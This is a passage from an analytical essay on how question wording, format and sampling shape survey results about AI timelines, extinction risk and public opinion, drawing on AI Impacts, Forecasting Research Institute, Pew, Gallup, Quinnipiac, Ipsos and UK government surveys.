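Nobody has established why the two formats produce different forecasts. One possibility is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will get there, whereas asking about the next 40 years implies that it may take that long. Another is that unsure people give cautious answers, which affect the forecast differently in each format. An unsure researcher might give chances of 20%, 40% and 60% for 10, 20 and 40 years, which puts the 50% point at about 30 years. Asked for dates instead, the same researcher might say 5,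 15 and 50 years, which puts the 50% point at 15 years.

In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. Others wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question asked for a number of years. The researchers deleted the impossible answers and converted the calendar years to numbers of years.

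To combine the formats, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, 24 years after the survey. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it would give the right answer only if the two formats erred in opposite directions by similar amounts. The curves were also gamma distributions, which eventually approach 100%, so they can't represent the belief that there is a real chance the milestone will never be reached.

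The combined forecast of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's forecast of 2060. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the formats, but question format didn't cause it, because the researchers used both formats in the same way each time.

Other surveys of AI forecasts have used both formats. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave each respondent either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. The fixed-date questions followed an explanation that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. That may stop some people from writing 50% when they mean "no idea", but it wouldn't remove the difference between the formats.

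### All tasks and all occupations

A second comparison in the AI Impacts survey produced an even larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every occupation. The forecasts for occupations were decades later in all three surveys, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

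| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both groups answered in the same mix of formats, so this gap comes from the wording and the preceding questions. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. It is unsurprising that they gave a late date for all occupations after thinking about such a hard case.

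Grace and colleagues list other possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

The survey also estimated the date indirectly by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years. The survey therefore produced estimates of 19, 24 or 93 years until human-level AI, depending on the question. A report that experts expected it "by 2047" gave the result of only one question, while another question's result was 2116.

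AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Four questions about extinction

Each respondent in 2023 also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

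| Outcome | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad" (one of five outcomes) | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Loss of control is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction. People could also use AI to make weapons, for example. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction through AI advances in general, but respondents gave it a higher average probability. The gap was 3.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 661 people answering about loss of control and 1,321 about AI advances. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

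The medians make this difference look larger than it was. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so a median tends to jump from one round number to the next. The share of people who answered 10% or more was only about four percentage points higher for loss of control, but that put the share above half, which doubled the median.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the average answer by 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Either most researchers thought the danger would come within a century if at all, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

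The time period covered by the question seemed to matter far more in a different Forecasting Research Institute project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years, and about a wider set of disasters that included the loss of half the world's population, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptical group gave 30%. The wider definition must account for some of the change, but in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger interpreted the results as mainly a disagreement about when AI would become dangerous. A survey that asked only about 2100 would have made the sceptics look almost unworried.

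The five-outcome question gave the lowest average, 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the questions that named extinction alone. The same people answered both, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. For the five-outcome question, they also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their estimates. But anyone who wanted to put 25% on an extremely bad outcome had to take it from the other four. When the question named extinction alone, respondents didn't have to assign probabilities to the alternatives. Some may also have counted disempowerment as "bad" rather than "extremely bad" when they had five outcomes.

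AI Impacts argues that the four medians, all 5% or 10%, show that researchers' views are robust to changes in the question. It adds that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines, so the result can't be due to worried researchers taking part more often. Both findings are good evidence against a distorted sample and sensitivity to wording. But all four questions asked for a percentage and gave no examples of rare events, so comparing them doesn't test the change that had such a large effect on the public's answers.

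Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some degree. They think a radical drop is unlikely, partly because researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This is weak evidence, because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it.

### A dispute over three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a large group of AI experts since 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the early results. One question described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The "moderate" scenario falls between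 these two.

*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that the experts hadn't given those probabilities. The question had asked them to predict what share of panelists would pick each scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030.

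One problem is that a share of people isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" because AI will have ended up between the moderate and rapid scenarios. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will match the rapid scenario so well that everyone picks it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both should answer 23%, although only the second thinks the whole panel might pick "rapid".

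The other problem is that even the closest scenario may describe the outcome poorly. If progress ran along a line, with the slow scenario at 0, the moderate one at 50 and the rapid one at 100, any outcome above 75 would be closest to "rapid", even if AI couldn't do several of the things in the description. An expert with no idea where progress will end up between 0 and 100 should predict shares of 25% for slow, 50% for moderate and 25% for rapid, while giving almost no chance to the rapid scenario as written. The published averages were 28%, 49% and 23%, which is close to what we would expect from a panel of such experts, though many other sets of opinions could produce the same averages.

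The institute accepted the objection and revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. This wording matches the question the experts were asked, but it is harder to understand and less useful to someone who wants to know how likely the scenario is. In a later edit to the same post, the critic cited the tournament's public survey as another case in which the institute's wording had changed people's estimates.

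The institute has a reason to ask about other people's judgments, since people may never agree on an objective test for "rapid progress", but anyone can count how many panelists say it has happened. A later question kept this advantage but asked for a probability rather than a share of panelists. In April and May 2026, the panel gave the probability that more than half of its members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms most human professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

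This question had a second part that is easy to misread. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100 and, if it happened at all, a median year of 2050. A reader might conclude that experts saw a 50% chance by 2050. But the year applies only if the event happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065 if it happened at all, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50% at some point between those years, perhaps around 2057. (Multiplying medians gives only an approximation.)

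### Bins and round numbers

Some surveys let people choose a range instead of writing a number. The AI Impacts survey asked how likely it was that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. According to this argument, AI systems that do nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median answer was "about even chance (41–60%)" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the median could have moved by up to 19 points without leaving that range.

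Ranges can make different answers look consistent, especially at the ends of the scale. Another question in the survey labelled its lowest range "very unlikely (<10%)". If the Forecasting Research Institute had used that range for AI-caused extinction, answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million would both have fallen into it, and the public would have seemed to hold the same view both times.

The way researchers summarise binned answers matters too. The institute's panel twice divided 100% among the levels of Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. In the same answers, the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. A small shift in someone's probabilities can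 change which level they rate most likely, just as a small shift in opinion can change which worry comes first on a capped list.

Even when people can write any probability, rounding can keep the median the same while their level of concern changes. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although concern clearly fell. The average estimate dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who answered 10% or more dropped from 48% to 38%.

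### Which format is more accurate?

Researchers can check how well people estimate the probabilities of some rare events, though not of extinction. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated the probabilities of rare events and avoided answers near 0% or 100%. One reason is the *end-of-scale effect*. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance can overshoot by ten points but can't undershoot by more than one, so errors don't cancel out and the average answer is too high.

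That is some evidence that answers given as percentages overstate the risk of very unlikely events, and that the public's 2% overstated what people believed. But the examples may have pushed answers too far the other way, so 1 in 30 million isn't necessarily correct either. Researchers also can't use these findings to correct experts' estimates of extinction without assuming that extinction is very unlikely, which is what people disagree about.

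Examples don't always push answers down. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One person's improvement proves little, but it shows how an example can give people something to compare with, which they don't have when thinking about AI and extinction.

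Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that was testing different ways to ask about low and medium probabilities. With a few hundred participants so far, some methods had produced more accurate forecasts of rare events than others, but Karger wasn't yet confident that the result would hold up. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* had earlier listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as one of the institute's priorities.

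The evidence is firmer on asking people to predict what others will say, as the scenario question did. The institute randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them questions about the near future. One group was offered no money for its answers, another could earn money for accuracy, and the third could earn money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups offered money were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. Asking people to predict others' judgments therefore needn't reduce accuracy, provided that those others are good forecasters and the researcher reports the answers as predictions of those forecasters' judgments.

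Over time, researchers can partly test whether fixed years or fixed probabilities work better by comparing both groups' forecasts with the dates on which AI systems managed each task. If a task became feasible sooner than either group predicted, the fixed-probability forecasts, which were earlier, will have been closer. But a format that makes every forecast earlier will do well whenever progress is faster than expected, whether or not it helps people express what they believe. A fairer test would include events that came later than expected or not at all.

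## Overall verdicts on AI across published polls

Pollsters often ask for a single judgment of AI as a whole, such as whether it will do more harm than good. Roser (2026) compared five such questions from 2026 in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. In every survey, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. The surveys were by Pew Research Center (2026), Quinnipiac University, Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (its summer survey) and Ipsos (reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

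| Survey | Question, in brief | Adults surveyed | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Negative ÷ positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, or the reverse? | 3,488, mostly online | 52% | 37% (equally concerned and excited) | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm than good, or the reverse? | 3,270, online | 39% | 52% (equal harm and good) | 9% | 4.3 |
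| Annenberg, June–July | Will AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years be positive or negative? (five-point scale) | 1,320, online | 39% | 35% (equal) | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more good than harm in your day-to-day life, or the reverse? | 1,397, by telephone | 55% | None offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? (scale up to "extremely") | 2,545, online | 57% | None reported | 42% | 1.4 |

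Negative views lead by at least 15 points in all five polls, which is more than chance could produce in samples of this size. Roser used only probability samples, with good reason, because opt-in panels can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% did when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

The surveys agree much less on how far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones. Pew's figures suggest that almost six Americans are negative about AI for every one who is positive, while Ipsos's suggest a ratio of about four to three.

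### What a middle answer does to the ratio

The three surveys with a middle answer have the three highest ratios. This is surprising, because in Schuman and Presser's experiments a middle answer usually drew people from both sides in proportion, which left the ratio about the same.

The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls are the closest pair, since both asked people to weigh harm against good and were conducted less than two months apart. If Gallup's middle answer had drawn the same share of each side of Quinnipiac's result, Gallup would have found about 30% expecting more harm and 18% expecting more good. It found 39% and 9%. Taken at face value, these results mean the middle answer drew 29% of the harm side and 74% of the good side.

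One possible reason is that people who like AI tend to like it only mildly, so they readily move to a middle answer. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and only 2% called it "extremely good". Annenberg's scale included "somewhat positive", which suits mild optimists, and its positive share was twice Gallup's.

An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), points the other way. When asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, 57% were negative and 34% positive, a ratio of 1.7. When asked for their overall view of AI, 46% were negative and 26% positive, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio hardly changed, even though far more people gave neither answer to the second question. The subject of the questions could also explain part of the gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac, since Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac about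 people's own lives. Only a split-sample experiment could separate the effect of subject from that of question format.

High ratios are also sensitive to small changes in the percentages. Pew's 9% is rounded, so the exact share in its sample could be anywhere from 8.5% to 9.5%. Rounding alone allows a ratio between 5.5 and 6.1.

### Concerned, excited, hopeful and scared

The wording of Pew's question probably also raises its ratio, because "concerned" is a fairly mild word and "excited" is a strong one. Someone who thinks AI will be useful on the whole may not feel excited about it.

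The check-all list of feelings that YouGov showed 1,132 Americans in March 2025 gives some idea of how much word choice matters. Respondents ticked about three feelings on average.

| Wary feelings | Share who ticked it | Other feelings | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54% | Curious | 35% |
| Concerned | 47% | Hopeful | 24% |
| Skeptical | 44% | Impressed | 23% |
| Scared | 22% | Excited | 19% |
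| Overwhelmed | 17% | Indifferent | 12% |

The ratio of "concerned" to "excited" is 2.5, but "hopeful" leads "scared" by two points, a difference that could be due to chance. A pollster who asked whether AI makes people more scared than hopeful might therefore get a much more even result than Pew does. We can't work out exactly what that result would be from the list, because people can tick both words without indicating which feeling is stronger.

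When a poll asks people to rate their concern and excitement separately, the balance between the two also depends on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's March survey, the share who were at least somewhat concerned was 2.3 times the share who were at least somewhat excited. If we count only the "very" concerned (38%) and "very" excited (6%) in the same responses, the ratio is 6.3.

The finding that strong feelings about AI are mostly negative holds up better. The Ipsos and Quinnipiac figures support it, as does Annenberg's poll, in which 21% of respondents expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

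### Has opinion soured?

The same surveys show different recent trends. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's figure for harm rose from 31% to 39% between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. But the share who were "more concerned" in Pew's surveys rose only from 50% to 52%, and 47% ticked "concerned" on YouGov's check-all lists in both March 2025 and spring 2026.

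These results can all be correct. A person who goes from slightly to deeply concerned gives Pew the same answer both times and picks the same option on YouGov's list. Quinnipiac's question is more sensitive to people near the middle, who have to choose a side or say they have no opinion. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell by only four points. Much of the rise in expected harm may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, rather than from people who had expected more good.

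Pew's largest change came earlier, between December 2022 and August 2023, when "more concerned" jumped from 38% to 52%. Roser notes that Pew's first survey, in 2021, used a longer question that defined AI and referred to "computer programs". The new wording can't explain the jump, because Pew had dropped the old version by December 2022, and the figure moved by just one point when it did.

The age of the sample seems to affect the results more than the question format does. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 29% of adults under 30 ticked "concerned", compared with 66% of those 65 and older. YouGov's drinks experiment showed that young people leave more applicable boxes unticked on check-all lists, but not nearly enough to produce that gap. When the same respondents rated AI's effects on society, 26% of the youngest group and 54% of the oldest expected negative effects, so changing the format didn't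 remove the difference.

The random-sample polls of 2026 show the opposite pattern. Annenberg found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Ipsos and Gallup also found young adults more negative than average. Part of the reversal may be because young people's views have worsened. But in Gallup's 2025 survey, 36% of young adults already saw more harm than good in AI, compared with 31% of all adults. YouGov's young volunteers may have liked AI more than other people their age.

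### Where the negative lead disappears

One of Roser's five surveys contains an exception to his title's claim that Americans are more negative than positive about AI "no matter how you ask". When Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. When the same people were asked on the same date whether AI was good or bad for society, "bad" led by 15 points. Only the subject of the question differed, so only that can explain the gap between the two results.

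Other pollsters have also found that people view AI less favorably when asked about society than when asked about daily life or their own lives. In a Fox News survey in November 2025, half of voters thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life, but 37% thought it was good for society. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 40% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 29% expected positive effects. For their own lives, 28% expected negative effects and 26% expected positive effects.

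However, questions about personal life don't always get favorable answers. When Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, harm still led by 21 points. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) also reports more negative than positive expectations, both for society and for respondents personally.

The overall lead may also be absent in some groups. Republicans were almost evenly split in the Ipsos poll, where 51% thought AI was good for society and 47% thought it was bad. In Pew's survey they appeared heavily negative, with 49% more concerned than excited and only about one in ten more excited than concerned.

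Naming a product can also change the results. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48% said good and 28% said bad, about six weeks after Pew had found five times as many people concerned as excited. By December, 41% said good and 40% said bad. The question offered balanced answers from "very good" to "very bad", with "neither" available, so the result can't be due to people agreeing with a one-sided statement.

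The polls support a narrower version of Roser's conclusion. In 2026, when a question names AI in general and asks about its effect on society or the country, more Americans answer negatively than positively. The 2025 polls and the questions about personal benefit don't support the claim that this is true "no matter how you ask".

### The Ipsos statement

The best-known exception to Roser's pattern used an agree-disagree statement, unlike any of his five questions. In 2025, Ipsos asked Americans about the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." According to Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, 42% thought the benefits were greater and 41% thought the drawbacks were.

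This result is within a few points of Quinnipiac's either-or question of April 2025, when 44% expected more harm and 38% more good. That is a fairer comparison than NBC's question about benefits and costs, which gave 34% to 57%. NBC polled in early 2026, after opinion had apparently worsened, so the larger difference may partly reflect timing rather than format.

Acquiescence could easily account for it. Suppose 7% of people agree with any statement, and everyone else answers as Quinnipiac's respondents did in April 2025:

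agree = 7% + 93% × 38% = 42%

disagree = 93% × 44% = 41%

The remaining 17% give neither answer, which also matches the Ipsos result. A 7% rate of automatic agreement is plausible, because it lies between the gaps that the 2025 experiment with opposite statements found on its two panels. The match doesn't prove that automatic agreement is the cause, because Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life rather than products, and many other combinations of causes would give the same three numbers.

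The phrase "products and services," rather than acquiescence, may explain the favorable answers. It prompts people to think of things they have chosen to use, such as a chatbot or a navigation app, and a person can find these useful while expecting AI to destroy jobs. The Napolitan result shows that such wording can produce a favorable answer without acquiescence.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) gives another reason not to attribute every favorable result to acquiescence. In October 2025, 45% of its 2,519 respondents agreed that AI would make life better, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Automatic agreement should raise both figures by a similar amount, so it can't easily explain why more people agreed with "better". In the same survey, 70% agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Both can be true,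 but a pollster who used only one of these statements could report a majority for either side, depending on the statement chosen.

An unusual sample could also have produced the tie. But recruiting volunteers wouldn't be enough to explain an even split, because YouGov's opt-in panel leaned negative about AI's effects on society in March 2025.

### What people were picturing

Another explanation, proposed by the research group Second Raven, is that people have different things in mind when they read "AI". On October 30, 2025, the group put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

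The more important difference was between people who had considered only how AI affects individuals and the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance.

| What people considered | Share of sample | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

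Second Raven wrote that people's answers depended "entirely" on what they were thinking about. The interviews can't show that. People answered first and explained themselves afterwards, so those who disliked AI may have mentioned society because it gave them the best reasons for their answer. People who think about society may also differ in other ways, such as how often they use AI.

Surveys that ask the same people about both society and their own lives suggest a smaller effect than the 31-point gap in agreement between Second Raven's two groups. Asking about personal life instead of society raised the share of "good" answers by 8 points in the Ipsos poll of October 2026 and by 13 points in the Fox News survey. Most of the Second Raven gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups, although people asked about their own lives can still think about society.

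Second Raven described its overall result as "familiar", but 50% to 20% is far from Ipsos's 42% to 41%. Weighting the two groups' answers by size gives about 51% agreement and 20% disagreement, so an arithmetic mistake doesn't explain the mismatch.

A different mix of the two groups can't explain it either. Even if every Ipsos respondent had considered society and answered like Second Raven's group, only 39% would have disagreed and 31% would have agreed. Ipsos found 41% and 42%, respectively. So Second Raven's explanation can't account for Ipsos's results on its own.

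The surveys may have offered different answer choices, but the article doesn't list them. In Second Raven's survey, 30% neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17% in Ipsos's. If only Second Raven offered a middle answer, that could explain why fewer people disagreed in its survey, but it should also have reduced agreement, which was 8 points higher. Chance can't explain the 21-point difference in disagreement either, because the margin of error for 500 people is about 4 points. Opinion was, if anything, becoming more negative during 2025, so a later date should also have lowered agreement.

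That leaves the people who took part as the most likely cause. Second Raven matched its sample to the census, which corrects for characteristics such as age but not for attitudes to technology. People willing to be interviewed by an AI probably like AI more than average. If so, the interviews still show that people interpret the question in different ways, but 64% is a poor estimate of how many Americans think only of individual effects.

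### Concern about human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser added the two figures together and wrote that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

That reading is defensible only if "a risk" means any risk at all. The question was about a threat that future systems "could potentially" pose, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how many people think the outcome is likely. Several other polls from 2026 come closer to measuring this.

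The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll that asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was that AI could destroy humanity. Ipsos listed human extinction among several possible consequences of AI and asked people to rate its risk. The Argument asked registered voters how likely extinction was.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
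| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico, September | Risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, September | Risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Ipsos, October | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument, June | Extinction is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | Almost certain | 17% |

The figures fall steadily as the questions set a higher threshold, as we would expect if respondents to the different polls broadly agreed about the size of the danger. Between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans seem to consider the danger substantial. The rest of Quinnipiac's 73% may be worried about something they think is unlikely. The Argument polled before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September survey, so its lower figure may partly reflect its date.

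Words for the size of a risk are vague. "Significant" could mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. The 17% who chose "almost certain" are hard to reconcile with the 2022 survey of college graduates, who answered in percentages and gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI. A median that low is compatible with a pessimistic minority, and the public may have become more worried since 2022. Some people may also have chosen "almost certain" to express strong feeling, or clicked it carelessly.

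Two questions in the same format can give very different figures. YouGov's 2025 survey also offered four levels of concern when it asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found 37% very or somewhat concerned, about half of Quinnipiac's 73%. YouGov's question described a more extreme outcome, lacked Quinnipiac's "could potentially", and offered "not sure", which 15% chose. The surveys were also eighteen months apart, and YouGov used volunteers on a website while Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers.

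Time accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Even the 2026 figure for liberals was below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults.

Democratic-leaning respondents see more risk from AI than Republican-leaning ones in several question formats, though the size of the gap varies. Ipsos found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

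A condition in the question can push the figures up again. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Respondents had to assume that proper safeguards would be missing, and "significant harm" covers much more than extinction. Someone who expects governments and companies to make AI safe could agree without being worried. The 50% is therefore not comparable with the table's estimates of how many people expect a catastrophe.

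### Comparing countries

Agree-disagree statements cause a further problem in comparisons between countries, because people in some countries may say yes more readily than people in others. Suppose that 5% of people in one country and 25% in another say yes to any statement, and that half of the remaining people in each country agree that "AI has more benefits than drawbacks". Measured agreement will be 52.5% in the first country and 62.5% in the second, so the second will look ten points more optimistic even though opinion is the same.

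Yes-saying is unlikely to explain the largest gaps between countries. If 80% of people in some country agreed with the Ipsos statement, compared with 42% of Americans, yes-saying could explain the whole difference only if it led about two-thirds of the people who would otherwise not have agreed to agree. That is far more than the American experiments found. Gaps of 10 or 15 points are much weaker evidence of a real difference in opinion than gaps of 40.

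Agree-disagree questions don't fully explain Americans' relative pessimism about AI. When Pew instead asked whether people were more concerned or more excited, concern was lower in many of 24 other countries than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Dreksler and colleagues' review likewise found that people in China and India were often more positive than those in the United States and Britain.

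Pew's question is hard to translate because the translator has to find a pair of words as unevenly matched as "concerned" and "excited". A slightly milder word for "excited" could make a whole country seem keener on AI. Respondents to the Ipsos statement may also have different products in mind. If people in one country think of a translation app and people in another think of software that rejects job applications, their answers will differ even if they would judge each product the same way.

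## Specific AI risks and benefits across published polls

Questions about specific risks and benefits, such as job losses or medical care, leave less to interpret than questions about AI as a whole, but their formats vary more. Most general questions are either-or or use a scale. For specific risks and benefits, pollsters also use lists, single choices and open questions.

Five effects of AI appear in enough polls to compare: false or inaccurate information, job loss, loss of privacy, loss of human control and better medical care.

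The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Respondents saw 13 possible concerns about AI and 13 possible benefits, and could select as many as they liked. In *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government survey from July and August 2024, 4,947 adults rated AI's impact on various areas of life from positive to negative.

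*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults. The survey measured concern about seven risks on a five-point scale, and half of the sample also rated AI's future impact on medical care. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who had rated AI's risks or benefits as high to give their main reason in their own words.

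| Survey | Format and answers counted | False information | Job loss | Privacy | Loss of control | Medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, US, August 2024 | Rating: "extremely" or "very" concerned; for medical care, positive impact | 66% | 56% | 70% | – | 44% |
| *Public attitudes to data and AI*, UK, July–August 2024 | Rating: negative impact; for medical care, positive impact | 44% | 40% | – | – | 52% |
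| Anthropic, US, 2026 (51,993 adults) | Rating: "somewhat worried" or above; for medical care, up to 3 choices from 17 | – | 64% | – | – | 48% |
| DSIT, UK, November 2025–March 2026 | Check-all lists of 13 | 74% | 63% | 69% | 57% at most | 40% at most |
| Politico, US, 2026 | Single biggest concern | – | 21% | – | – | – |
| Pew Research Center, US, June 2025 (1,515 on risks, 687 on benefits) | Open question: main reason | 18% | 9% | 3% | 17% | 13% |

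The two "at most" figures are upper limits because DSIT's summary lists only the most common answers. It would have included loss of control and better medical care if they had scored higher. None of these surveys asked a yes-or-no question about each risk.

Percentages for job loss range from 9% to 64%, and those for privacy from 3% to 70%. On the open question, about 5% of all adults gave job loss as a reason and about 2% gave privacy, so the ranges would be slightly wider if that question's percentages were calculated as shares of all adults.

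Format can't explain every difference between the polls' results on medical care. A cap on the number of choices can only lower the share who choose an item, yet 48% chose curing diseases from Anthropic's capped list, while no more than 40% chose "improved diagnosis and treatment of medical conditions" from DSIT's check-all list. Anthropic also asked Americans what they hoped for, while DSIT asked British people what they saw as benefits, and curing diseases is more appealing than improving diagnosis and treatment.

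Support for medical AI also depends on how doctors would use it. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found in a US poll by the research company Public First that 37% supported using AI to diagnose patients, but 70% did if a human doctor double-checked the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) used somewhat less vague questions, asking 3,513 people in the UK about eight particular uses of AI, including assessing cancer risk from a scan. But figures for a particular use aren't comparable with those for AI in general, and people know some uses much better than others. In the UK survey, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare benefits.

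### Does the order hold?

In the experiments described earlier, check-all lists and item-by-item questions usually produced nearly the same ranking of items. A survey covering more AI risks helps check whether this holds for them too. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns, shown one at a time in random order. On average, misinformation worried them most. Job loss ranked fourth, handing more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence 13th.

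The four risks in the table make six pairs. These are the results from the surveys that included both risks in a pair:

| Pair | Ratings | Check-all list | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information or job loss | False information | False information | False information |
| False information or loss of control | False information | False information | Almost equal |
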